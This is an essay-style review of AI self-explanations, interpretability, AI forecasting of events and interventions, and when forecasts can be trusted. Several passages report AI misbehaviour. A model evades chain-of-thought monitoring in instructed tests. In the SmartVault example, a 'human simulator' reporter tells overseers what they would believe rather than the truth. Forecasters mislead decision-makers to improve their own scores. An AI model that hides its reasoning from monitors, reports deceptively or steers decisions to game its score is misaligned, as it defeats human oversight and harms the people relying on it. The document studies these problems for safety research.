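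An explanation might help an observer without containing any knowledge of the model's reasoning. It could simply be a sensible guess about why anyone would give that answer. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

| Family of the tested model | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
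|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models explained their own decisions better than other models did, even stronger ones. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The table supports this, but other models that had seen only the question and the answer achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit does not depend on a model having insight into itself.

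Explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction in about 6 to 9 per cent of cases for the leading models and up to 15 per cent for the smallest. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do if going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. The principle still required going straight, but the model chose to swerve, which would kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

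This pair of answers suggests, but can't prove, that the victims' gender decided the matter and the stated principle hid this, since each model answered each question only once and may have been inconsistent. In the questions about income, explanations were more likely to mislead when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did. Hidden bias was therefore not the usual source of misleading explanations. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

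A patient cannot tell whether her explanation is among the misleading ones. The paper acknowledges that the gain measures average performance and cannot guarantee safety in critical uses. It also leaves open whether explanations would be equally informative if a model had an incentive to hide its reasoning.

### Human observers

All of those observers were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a normalised gain of about 5 per cent. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

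Participants' comments show how an explanation can help or mislead. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible students. A participant made good use of this criterion, concluding that the model would not consider lunch guaranteed for most students. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous. The researchers cite this as an example of a plausible detail that did not determine the model's next answer.

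Language models gained far more from the same kind of help. A weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge gained less because it already predicted well without explanations. Unlike the human participants, the judges could decline to infer an answer if they had too little information, so part of their improvement may come from guessing more often. The main language-model judge matched people's predictions only about 60 per cent of the time, so the gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* may not carry over to human readers.

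The gains also depended on how the researchers constructed the second question. They replaced a word, so that "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" became a question about a sports car, changed "all birds" to "some birds", added background facts, or had a language model write a new question. Replacing a word usually produced the largest gains for the weaker judge. For the stronger judge, changing words such as "all" was among the best methods, and adding facts helped much less than it had for the weaker one. An explanation therefore has no single score for usefulness, and a company could make its model's explanations look better or worse by choosing different test questions.

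Most advice is more than a yes or a no. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to longer answers from an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. They split each explanation into separate points and checked how many reappeared in the model's answer to a new question where they should also apply. For example, if the model's explanation for recommending an allergy test was a patient's persistent sneezing, it should recommend the test to the next patient with the same symptoms.

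When the model summarised news articles, 81 to 89 per cent of the points reappeared, but only 51 to 59 per cent did when it gave medical suggestions. The medical figures are less certain because the program that split up the explanations was correct only 57 per cent of the time. Still, the results suggest a model may describe a general skill, such as summarising, much better than how it applies medical knowledge to a particular patient.

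### Studying the model from inside

Researchers can use feature attribution instead of asking a model for its reasons. A popular method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features of a case one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

The average can hide what a person needs to know. Suppose low income and high debts together raise an applicant's risk score by 20 points. In one model, each adds 10 points by itself. In another, neither has any effect alone, but the combination adds 20. SHAP gives the same explanation of both models:

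| | Adds separately | Matters only in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of income, according to SHAP | 10 | 10 |
| Contribution of debts, according to SHAP | 10 | 10 |
| Fall in the score if she pays off her debts | 10 | 20 |

A more elaborate version also reports the effects of combinations of features. In a 2023 talk, the machine-learning theorist Ulrike von Luxburg presented a proof that this version describes a model exactly if it includes combinations as large as any the model uses. For the readable pneumonia model, pairs would be enough. But a deep network may combine hundreds of features, and even 100 features form about 10^30 possible groups. Jessica, who reported the talk on a statistics blog, writes that the methods provably work in simple cases, where people hardly need them, and that any guarantee for complex networks is of little use.

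Von Luxburg thought the problem was worse when the explainer and the user have different interests. Different attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently, so a bank could choose the explanation that reveals least and still call it faithful by some definition. She concluded that laws granting a right to explanation don't address this problem. Her criticism seems right for laws that accept any recognised method, though a court that can inspect the model has more evidence.

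Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the steps inside a network that produce an output. Its advantage over a written explanation is that researchers can test a proposed step by changing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas, and when they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is good evidence that the model had worked out the state as an intermediate step.

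The same work documented a false self-explanation. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human texts and learned to do addition separately.

But Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were short. They also traced the steps in a more readable substitute for the network, so Rudin's objection to imitations applies. Experiments on the original network, like the one with Texas, partly answer that objection. Specialists can therefore sometimes establish that a step contributed to an answer, but they cannot routinely give a doctor a complete account of why a model recommended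 a treatment.

Showing that something is absent is harder still. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that such methods are unlikely to give high confidence that an advanced model is not deceptive. They make errors and leave part of the network's activity unexplained, so a search that finds no deception may have missed it. Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one safeguard among several, which is a more modest role than Amodei's scan and, on present evidence, more realistic.

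Newer work tries to make a model's internals easier to question. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in words. These oracles could recover some information that a model had learned in training but that did not appear in the text it was processing. A company might one day ask such an oracle whether an applicant's postcode had affected her score. As with Durán and Jongsma's heatmap, the company would need a reason to believe the oracle, probably a track record on cases where researchers already know the answer.

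### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

Developers also read chains of thought to catch a model planning something it should not do. The text does not have to be fully faithful for this, because a chain of thought that omits many influences can still reveal a plan to cheat on a test. Its usefulness for this purpose depends on its monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect particular kinds of behaviour by reading it.

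In March 2026 this looked fairly secure, since OpenAI had found that its models could hardly ever control the form of their written reasoning on request, as The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported. In September the company released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A clean chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence of good intentions than it used to be, and OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that do not rely on it. The results do not show that Astra ordinarily hides its intentions, because they come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than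 Sol.

The trend may continue. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has since reported that a later version is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Fortune (2026) reports that a change in Astra's internal design alarmed several safety experts. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all. Companies also have a commercial reason to make models write less. Inc. Russia describes OpenAI research in which a small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor, but the extra text costs money and takes time.

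### A faithful explanation of a bad guide to action

Even a perfect score on these tests would not give a doctor a forecast of a treatment's effect. In one task in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models used a patient's record, including whether she had received radiotherapy, to predict whether her breast cancer would return. With a normalised gain of 1, an observer would always know how the model's answer would change if that detail were different, but not how giving her radiotherapy would affect her cancer.

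Suppose, with invented numbers, that radiotherapy reduces the risk of recurrence from 40 to 30 per cent in women with advanced tumours, and that doctors give it only to them. Among the other women, 10 per cent have a recurrence. A model trained on these women's records, without data on how advanced each tumour was, would predict a risk of 30 per cent with radiotherapy and 10 per cent without it. An explanation could correctly state that the model rated a woman as high risk because she had received radiotherapy. The explanation would pass every test of whether it was true of the model, but a doctor who therefore withheld radiotherapy from a woman with an advanced tumour would raise her risk from 30 to 40 per cent.

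## How accurately consequences can be forecast

The doctor considering radiotherapy knew exactly why the model rated her patient as high risk, but she had no forecast of how the patient would fare with and without it. Whether the doctor should believe such a forecast depends partly on how often similar forecasts come true.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers judge many forecasts together, because an event given a 70 per cent chance can fail to happen without the forecast being wrong. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and the same holds for her other percentages.

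The most common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result. The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster makes three predictions:

| Event | Probability | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates rise | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Train drivers strike | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| The river floods | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

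Her Brier score is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. If the true chance of an event is 70 per cent, forecasting 70 per cent gives an expected score of 0.21, while forecasting 100 per cent gives 0.30.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30 of 100 days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 60 per cent on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. She says 10 per cent on the other 60, and it rains on 6. She is equally well calibrated but has a better score, 0.15, because she is better at telling wet days from dry ones.

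### AI forecasts of world events

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of AI forecasting. Its questions have no known answer when the forecasters reply. Software generates some of them from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

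In October 2025 superforecasters still led AI systems on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). By July 2026 the institute could no longer statistically distinguish superforecasters from several AI systems, including ones from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. AI systems had matched superforecasters on the database questions in May. By July, Cassi AI's system was also ahead of them on the market questions, which had seemed to require more judgment.

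The comparison is weaker than it sounds. The superforecasters last took part in 2024 and answered different questions, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the new ones. It planned a new round with them for autumn 2026. *The copier line*, an analysis of the scoring code, points out that the superforecasters' result on market questions rests on only 57 resolved questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

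Forecasting tournaments compare people and AI systems on the same questions. In February 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI system won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would spread to at least five people who had not been passengers. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the cup's forecasts extend only about four months ahead.

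I would be surprised if a fresh comparison put the best AI systems far behind the best people on questions of this kind.

 

But almost all of these questions ask what will happen, whereas advice depends on what will happen if somebody acts. A forecaster could correctly predict that the hantavirus would spread without knowing whether a quarantine would have stopped it.

### Forecasts of what an action will cause

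Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes the question of whether the economy is likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections from the question of whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue into 2027, so the answer to the first question could be yes even if their victory did no harm. About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement.

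One proposed way to estimate an event's effect from conditional forecasts is to ask for many of them. An AI system could forecast the economy for every combination of ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the Democrats win and whether the country is at war. There are 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to work through, but forecasting them all would take a program little computation. Comparing forecasts that differ only in whether the Democrats win then gives an estimate of the victory's own effect on the economy. This is the same correction as separating mild from severe asthma attacks, and it fails in the same way if the list leaves out a fact that affects both the vote and the economy.

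Causal forecasts are hard to score because only one history happens. Researchers have therefore turned to Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations trade, research and fight. They can save a game, change one thing, and play both versions onwards. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, tried this with two changes, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, built a much larger test with eleven kinds of change, such as altering a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour. They scored each model's predicted effects by

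capture = 1 − (total error in predicted effects / total size of actual effects)

If a change raises a civilisation's income by 10 and the model predicts 25, the capture is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. A model that predicts no effect scores 0.

In the main setting, all eleven language models scored below 0, from −0.65 for the worst to −0.08 for the best, Claude Opus 5. Most predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but they often exaggerated the size. They also revised their forecasts about as much after trivial changes as after real ones, a fault that would lead an adviser to recommend actions that achieve nothing.

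Skill at ordinary forecasting did not reliably carry over to forecasting the effects of interventions. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at predicting quantities when nobody intervened, but it was second at predicting the size of effects and eighth at predicting their direction. Knowledge of the game helped a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 by itself, while an expert system built on it, with tools and a manual of the game's workings, scored +0.13. Even a forecaster with complete knowledge would have scored only about +0.39, because chance also causes differences between the two versions of a game.

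Forecasts can also be checked against the results of randomised experiments. In a *Nature* paper cited by *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues claim that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. An early version of the work, from 2024, tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments and found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. This means that the model tended to predict larger effects where the actual effects were larger. The predicted sizes could still be wrong, since a model that doubled every effect would have a perfect correlation.

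*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that a model's ability to simulate realistic answers does not show that it can predict how an intervention would change them. Suppose 52 per cent of people support a tax, and 55 per cent do after reading an argument for it. A model that simulates 53 per cent support in both groups is within two points each time but misses the entire three-point effect. Survey experiments are also easier to forecast than policies, because they measure what people answer within minutes, whereas a tax changes what people do over years.

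### Simulating before acting

An AI agent could avoid some of these difficulties by running a simulator before it acts. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) gave nine models that option in four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a way through rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. The simulator was a copy of the task itself, so its predictions were accurate.

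| Model | Attempts in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Access to a simulator raised average success by one or two percentage points for two of the nine models and lowered it for six. Requiring the models to simulate before acting made results even worse. On four sets of questions about images, the simulator was a video generator. GPT-5 never used it, and no model's average accuracy changed by more than about a percentage point.

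The models often repeated simulations without making progress, or simulated only the action they already favoured. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several options and comparing the results. The one clear success was GPT-5, which crossed the frozen lake in 89 per cent of attempts with access to the simulator and 77 per cent without it. These models are now old, and later ones may use simulators better. But the study shows that an accurate forecast is of little use if an agent does not request it at the right time or use it well.

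*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results in a narrower field. Agents that do machine-learning research write programs that can take hours to run. The researchers trained a small model on records of about 497,000 such programs to predict what each would print, including error messages and final scores. On 1,700 new programs, its predictions matched the real output 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for the best larger model without this training.

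The model also outputs a confidence level, and the agent runs a program for real whenever confidence is low or the predicted score would be a new best. With this help, agents achieved average results up to 22.1 per cent higher while spending less time on real runs. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the new programs addressed the same 17 tasks as the training records and anyone could check a prediction by running the program. Doctors, by contrast, have no archive of half a million patients who received each treatment under known conditions.

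An agent that performs better after being trained to predict what it will observe next has not necessarily become better at foreseeing consequences. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model for simulated household tasks by rewarding it for predicting its next observation. They trained a second copy to predict observations from unrelated moments and rewarded a third at random.

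| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Wrong observations | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% |

The copy with the wrong observations became much worse at predicting but kept most of the improvement in its actions. After any of the three kinds of training, the model considered more alternatives and got stuck in loops less often, which probably explains much of the improvement. A company that wants people to trust its adviser's forecasts should therefore test them directly.

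### Stopping a mistake in time

Sometimes a warning before the next step is enough, without a forecast of the distant future. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether one AI model could supervise another in the simulated back office of an online shop. The supervised model handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Before each irreversible action by that model, such as sending a refund, the supervisor saw the work so far and could replace the action with another. It could do this once per run and did not know how the run would end.

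The researchers used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 heading for success. To measure the benefit, they let the worker continue five times after the supervisor's action and five times after the worker's own original action, then compared the success rates.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Intervened in succeeding runs | Rise in success rate of failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
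| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 points |

The supervisors were very good at recognizing that a run was going wrong but much worse at choosing an action that would save it. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points higher on the same runs when it saw each whole failed run afterwards. During live supervision, it often intervened early and told the worker to read a document, but the worker could still make the same mistake. Being able to explain failures is therefore weak evidence of being able to prevent them, although the gap was statistically clear for only one of the four models tested both ways.

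Detection would probably be harder in ordinary use. Canale and Soulis kept only runs whose outcome was fairly stable when the worker tried again, which removed the borderline cases. Failures may also be much rarer outside the test. If 50 of 1,000 runs were failing, a supervisor as accurate as Gemini would catch about 48 of them and interrupt about 76 good runs, so most of its warnings would be false. False alarms did almost no harm in the test, but a hospital could not assume the same.

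### Why accuracy falls with distance

Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and one wrong step spoils all the later ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets through 100 steps is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

To have a 90 per cent chance of predicting 100 steps correctly, a model would need to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time at each step. In practice, some errors cancel out while others grow, as in the atmosphere, where weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days. New observations can reduce the number of steps that must be predicted at once. A robot that checks its true position every ten steps only has to predict ten steps at a time, and if it is right 99 per cent of the time at each step, it has about a 90 per cent chance of getting all ten right (0.99^10).

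Lee and colleagues measured how forecasts worsen with distance in the strategy game Freeciv. They showed nine models the state of a game and asked yes-or-no questions about later turns. The average Brier score, where lower is better, rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210. Answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25, so the models did worse than that on the most distant questions. Distance can explain why they knew less, but a score above 0.25 also means that they were overconfident.

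Skilled forecasters can predict further ahead. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Nobody has yet properly tested AI systems on questions that take years to resolve.

Consequences are also hard to forecast because people may change their plans when they hear a forecast. For example, if drivers hear that a road will be clear, enough of them may choose it to cause congestion.

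Simulators also leave out whatever their makers did not foresee. Qian and colleagues imagine a household robot that opens a window to let out smoke. The wind blows loose papers into a spill and spreads it. In a simulator without wind, the plan would look safe however many times the robot ran it, because repeated runs only show futures the simulator can produce. Freeciv avoids this problem because its rules determine everything that can happen in the game. But Lee and colleagues warn that skill at forecasting computer-controlled players may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do.

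Forecasters who don't use a simulator have a similar weakness. They usually start from how often something has happened before, which is a poor guide in new situations. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

### When a rough forecast is enough

A person choosing between two options needs to know which is better, and she may be able to tell even from inaccurate forecasts, because errors that affect both options equally do not change their ranking. Suppose one route to the airport takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 32, and forecasts for each are typically off by 5 minutes. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the forecasts will rank the routes correctly only about 61 per cent of the time. If nearly all of the error comes from traffic that delays both routes equally, and only about 1 minute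 of error is specific to each route, the ranking will be correct about 92 per cent of the time.

The choice is even easier for the asthmatic patients. In the invented records, doctors might estimate the risk of death at home as 20 per cent when it was really 40, but both figures are so far above the 5 per cent risk in intensive care that they would still choose intensive care.

This reply works less well when the better option also has larger drawbacks. Suppose a drug has side effects that a patient considers as bad as 2 points of pain. If a model predicts that the drug will relieve 4 points and it relieves only 1, the model has the direction right, but she is worse off for taking the drug. The language models in the Freeciv tests often overestimated effects in this way. In the main setting, 17 to 35 per cent of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice the true effect,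 depending on the model.

Other decisions require only knowing that the harm will stay below some limit. A woman who lends a friend £100 cannot lose more than that on the loan, however badly she has judged him, so she does not have to trust a forecast. A city can limit the damage from new parking prices in much the same way by trying them in one district for a month.

A limit based on the forecaster's own estimate is much less secure. Lee and colleagues describe an analysis of a model's predictions of how much money civilisations in the game would have. The real amount should have fallen below the model's stated 10 per cent lower limit about one time in ten, but for predictions 180 to 210 turns ahead, it did so about half the time.

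## Whether a forecast can be trusted if the forecaster is not understood

A doctor who has a forecast for each treatment can choose a treatment without knowing why an AI system recommends it. But she still needs a reason to believe the forecasts. If they come from a system that nobody understands, she has to justify trusting the forecasts, just as she would have had to justify trusting the advice. She could ask a second system how likely the first is to be right, but then she would need a reason to believe the second.

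People usually stop this regress with a track record. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can trust weather forecasts because she has compared many of them with the weather. This works because anyone can see whether it rained, and because a forecast has no effect on the rain. A track record is much weaker evidence when people cannot tell what happened, or when the forecast helps cause the result.

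### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a case in which people cannot tell what happened. An AI system protects a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which has a camera and many devices for stopping robbers. The system's learned world model, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video it predicts the camera would show if the system carried them out. People judge some of these predicted videos, and another program learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video people would like.

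The owner does not have to understand the actions, which may be far too complicated for him. He looks at the predicted video, which shows the diamond on its pedestal. But a plan that stops a robber produces the same video as one that lets him take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, or one that tampers with the camera. The forecast is accurate in every case, because the camera will show what the predictor forecast. Even a perfect record of predicting videos would not help the owner tell these plans apart.

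More cameras would make such tricks harder. Christiano and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this, because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They would rather question the predictor. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, it must somehow have inferred that there is a fake on the pedestal. They call this latent knowledge, which is information the predictor uses but its output does not reveal. If the owner could ask whether the real diamond was still there and get the answer "no", he could reject the plan without understanding the trick.

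### Two reporters that pass the same test

The obvious method is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions in words. Developers would train it on simple plans, such as a weak system's clumsy attempt to cover the camera, because people can tell what happened and supply the right answers. They would then hope that it also answered honestly about sophisticated plans, where people do not know what happened.

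Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator finds what the predictor's activity represents about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person who watched the predicted video would believe, and answers accordingly. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they would reply:

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
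|---|---|---|
| The system locks the door and the diamond stays | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it after an obvious attempt to cover the camera | No | No |
| A robber takes it by a trick that no viewer could notice | No | Yes |

The training cases resemble the first two rows, where the honest reporter and the human simulator give identical answers, so nothing in the data favours the honest reporter. If the people who label the videos sometimes make mistakes, the data favour the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes. Nobody knows the right answer in the cases that matter, unlike in tests of self-explanations, where researchers at least know what hint they planted.

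Christiano and colleagues spend most of the report trying to find a better method. They treat the search as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that method would fail.

- The builder has a person invent tricks and label the resulting videos, since he knows answers that a viewer would get wrong. The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate an exceptionally careful viewer, who checks for every trick a person could invent. It would still miss tricks based on facts that nobody knows.
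- The builder has AI assistants teach people those facts. But it may take far less computation to train a good predictor than to teach people what it has learned, so they might never catch up.
- The builder penalises complicated reporters, because simulating a whole person seems harder than looking up one fact. But if the predictor represents the room as atoms, finding "diamond" among them could be more complicated still.
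- The builder penalises reporters whose answers to similar cases do not fit together. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to keep its false answers consistent.

The breaker needs only one conceivable case to win a round, so these replies do not show that training would usually produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues chose this severe standard because they fear that a method that works on present systems could fail on more capable ones with little warning. That is a good reason for researchers to keep looking for a better method. But a hospital considering a particular system would also want to know how likely the failure is, which the game cannot measure.

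### Evidence from language models

Researchers have looked for latent knowledge in language models that give false answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) considers a model that can answer as either a truthful or an untruthful character. If the network represents what the truthful character knows only while playing that character, nobody can extract the truth from it while it gives false answers. If the network always represents this knowledge, a probe might find it even then.

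There is some evidence for the more hopeful possibility. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. In 2022, Burns and colleagues also found patterns in a network's activity that carry information about whether a statement is true, and they did so without labelled answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* infers that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

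*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and then having it answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. But every evaluator in training has limits, so the model might learn to satisfy either an evaluator who knows everything or only an extremely careful human, whom the best tricks would still fool.

Activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity, are also a kind of reporter. Researchers can test all these methods only on cases where they already know the truth. The owner of the diamond needs a method that works when nobody knows the truth, and success in those tests is limited evidence that a method will work in that situation.

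### Forecasts that steer the decision

Even when everyone can see the result, a forecaster can sometimes improve its score by misleading people. Suppose treatment A cures half of patients and treatment B cures a quarter. A hospital asks for a forecast of each and gives the patient whichever has the higher one. It then scores only that forecast, by its squared error as in the Brier score, because nobody will see how she would have fared with the other treatment. If the true chance of a cure is p and the forecaster reports it honestly,

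expected squared error = p × (1 − p)

Honest forecasts lead the hospital to choose A, with an expected error of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the forecaster reports A's chance as 0.2 instead, the hospital chooses B, and the expected error is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The forecaster therefore lowers its expected error by steering the hospital towards the worse treatment. The false forecast for A doesn't count against it, because nobody tests A, and its forecast for B is exactly right. Over many patients, this forecaster would build up a better record than an honest one, although half as many patients would be cured.

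*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example with the same probabilities, taken from Othman and Sandholm. They proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove the problem for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast.

Prediction markets, in which people trade on their forecasts, can have the same fault. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who uses prediction markets to choose between two software developers. The markets give developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 per cent. The markets pay her only for improving the forecast for the developer the manager hires, so she earns nothing if the manager hires B. She can profit by raising A's forecast to 70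 per cent and pretending that B is incompetent until B's forecast falls below that, so that the manager hires A.

Chen and colleagues prove that the manager can remove this incentive only by leaving every option some chance of being the one chosen. A simple way to do it is to choose at random, with unequal chances, and divide each score by the chance that its option had. Suppose the hospital gives the treatment with the higher forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. If A has the higher forecast,

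expected penalty = 0.9 × (error for A / 0.9) + 0.1 × (error for B / 0.1) = error for A + error for B

The chances cancel out, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing which treatment the hospital prefers. Honest forecasts give a total expected error of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Reporting A's chance as 0.2 raises the expected error for A to 0.34 and the total to 0.5275.

Under this remedy, one in ten patients gets the worse treatment, which reduces the average chance of a cure from 50 to 47.5 per cent. The hospital could give B only 1 per cent of the time, but then each error about B would count a hundred times. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that such small chances make rewards vary widely and expose the decision-maker to large losses. Hudson adds that a model trained this way would need more and more data as the chances shrank,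 and that people may refuse to carry out a terrible option that a random draw selected. The hospital would sometimes have to send an asthmatic patient home with pneumonia even though its doctors believed he should be in intensive care. A randomised trial also assigns treatments at random, but doctors usually run one when they are unsure which treatment is better.

Another remedy, which Hudson attributes to Oesterheld and Conitzer, is to let the forecaster choose the action and to reward the forecaster in proportion to how good the result is. Someone then has to score every possible result by how good it would be. The owner of the SmartVault tried to do this by rating videos.

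### Forecasts that make themselves true

The hospital's forecaster affected the result only by affecting the choice of treatment. A public forecast can affect many people's choices at once. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their own. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, then

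chance of a run = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The formula gives back the published probability when p is 10, 60 or 90 per cent, so each of those forecasts would be accurate. Working out the expected squared error for these and two other forecasts gives:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
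| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

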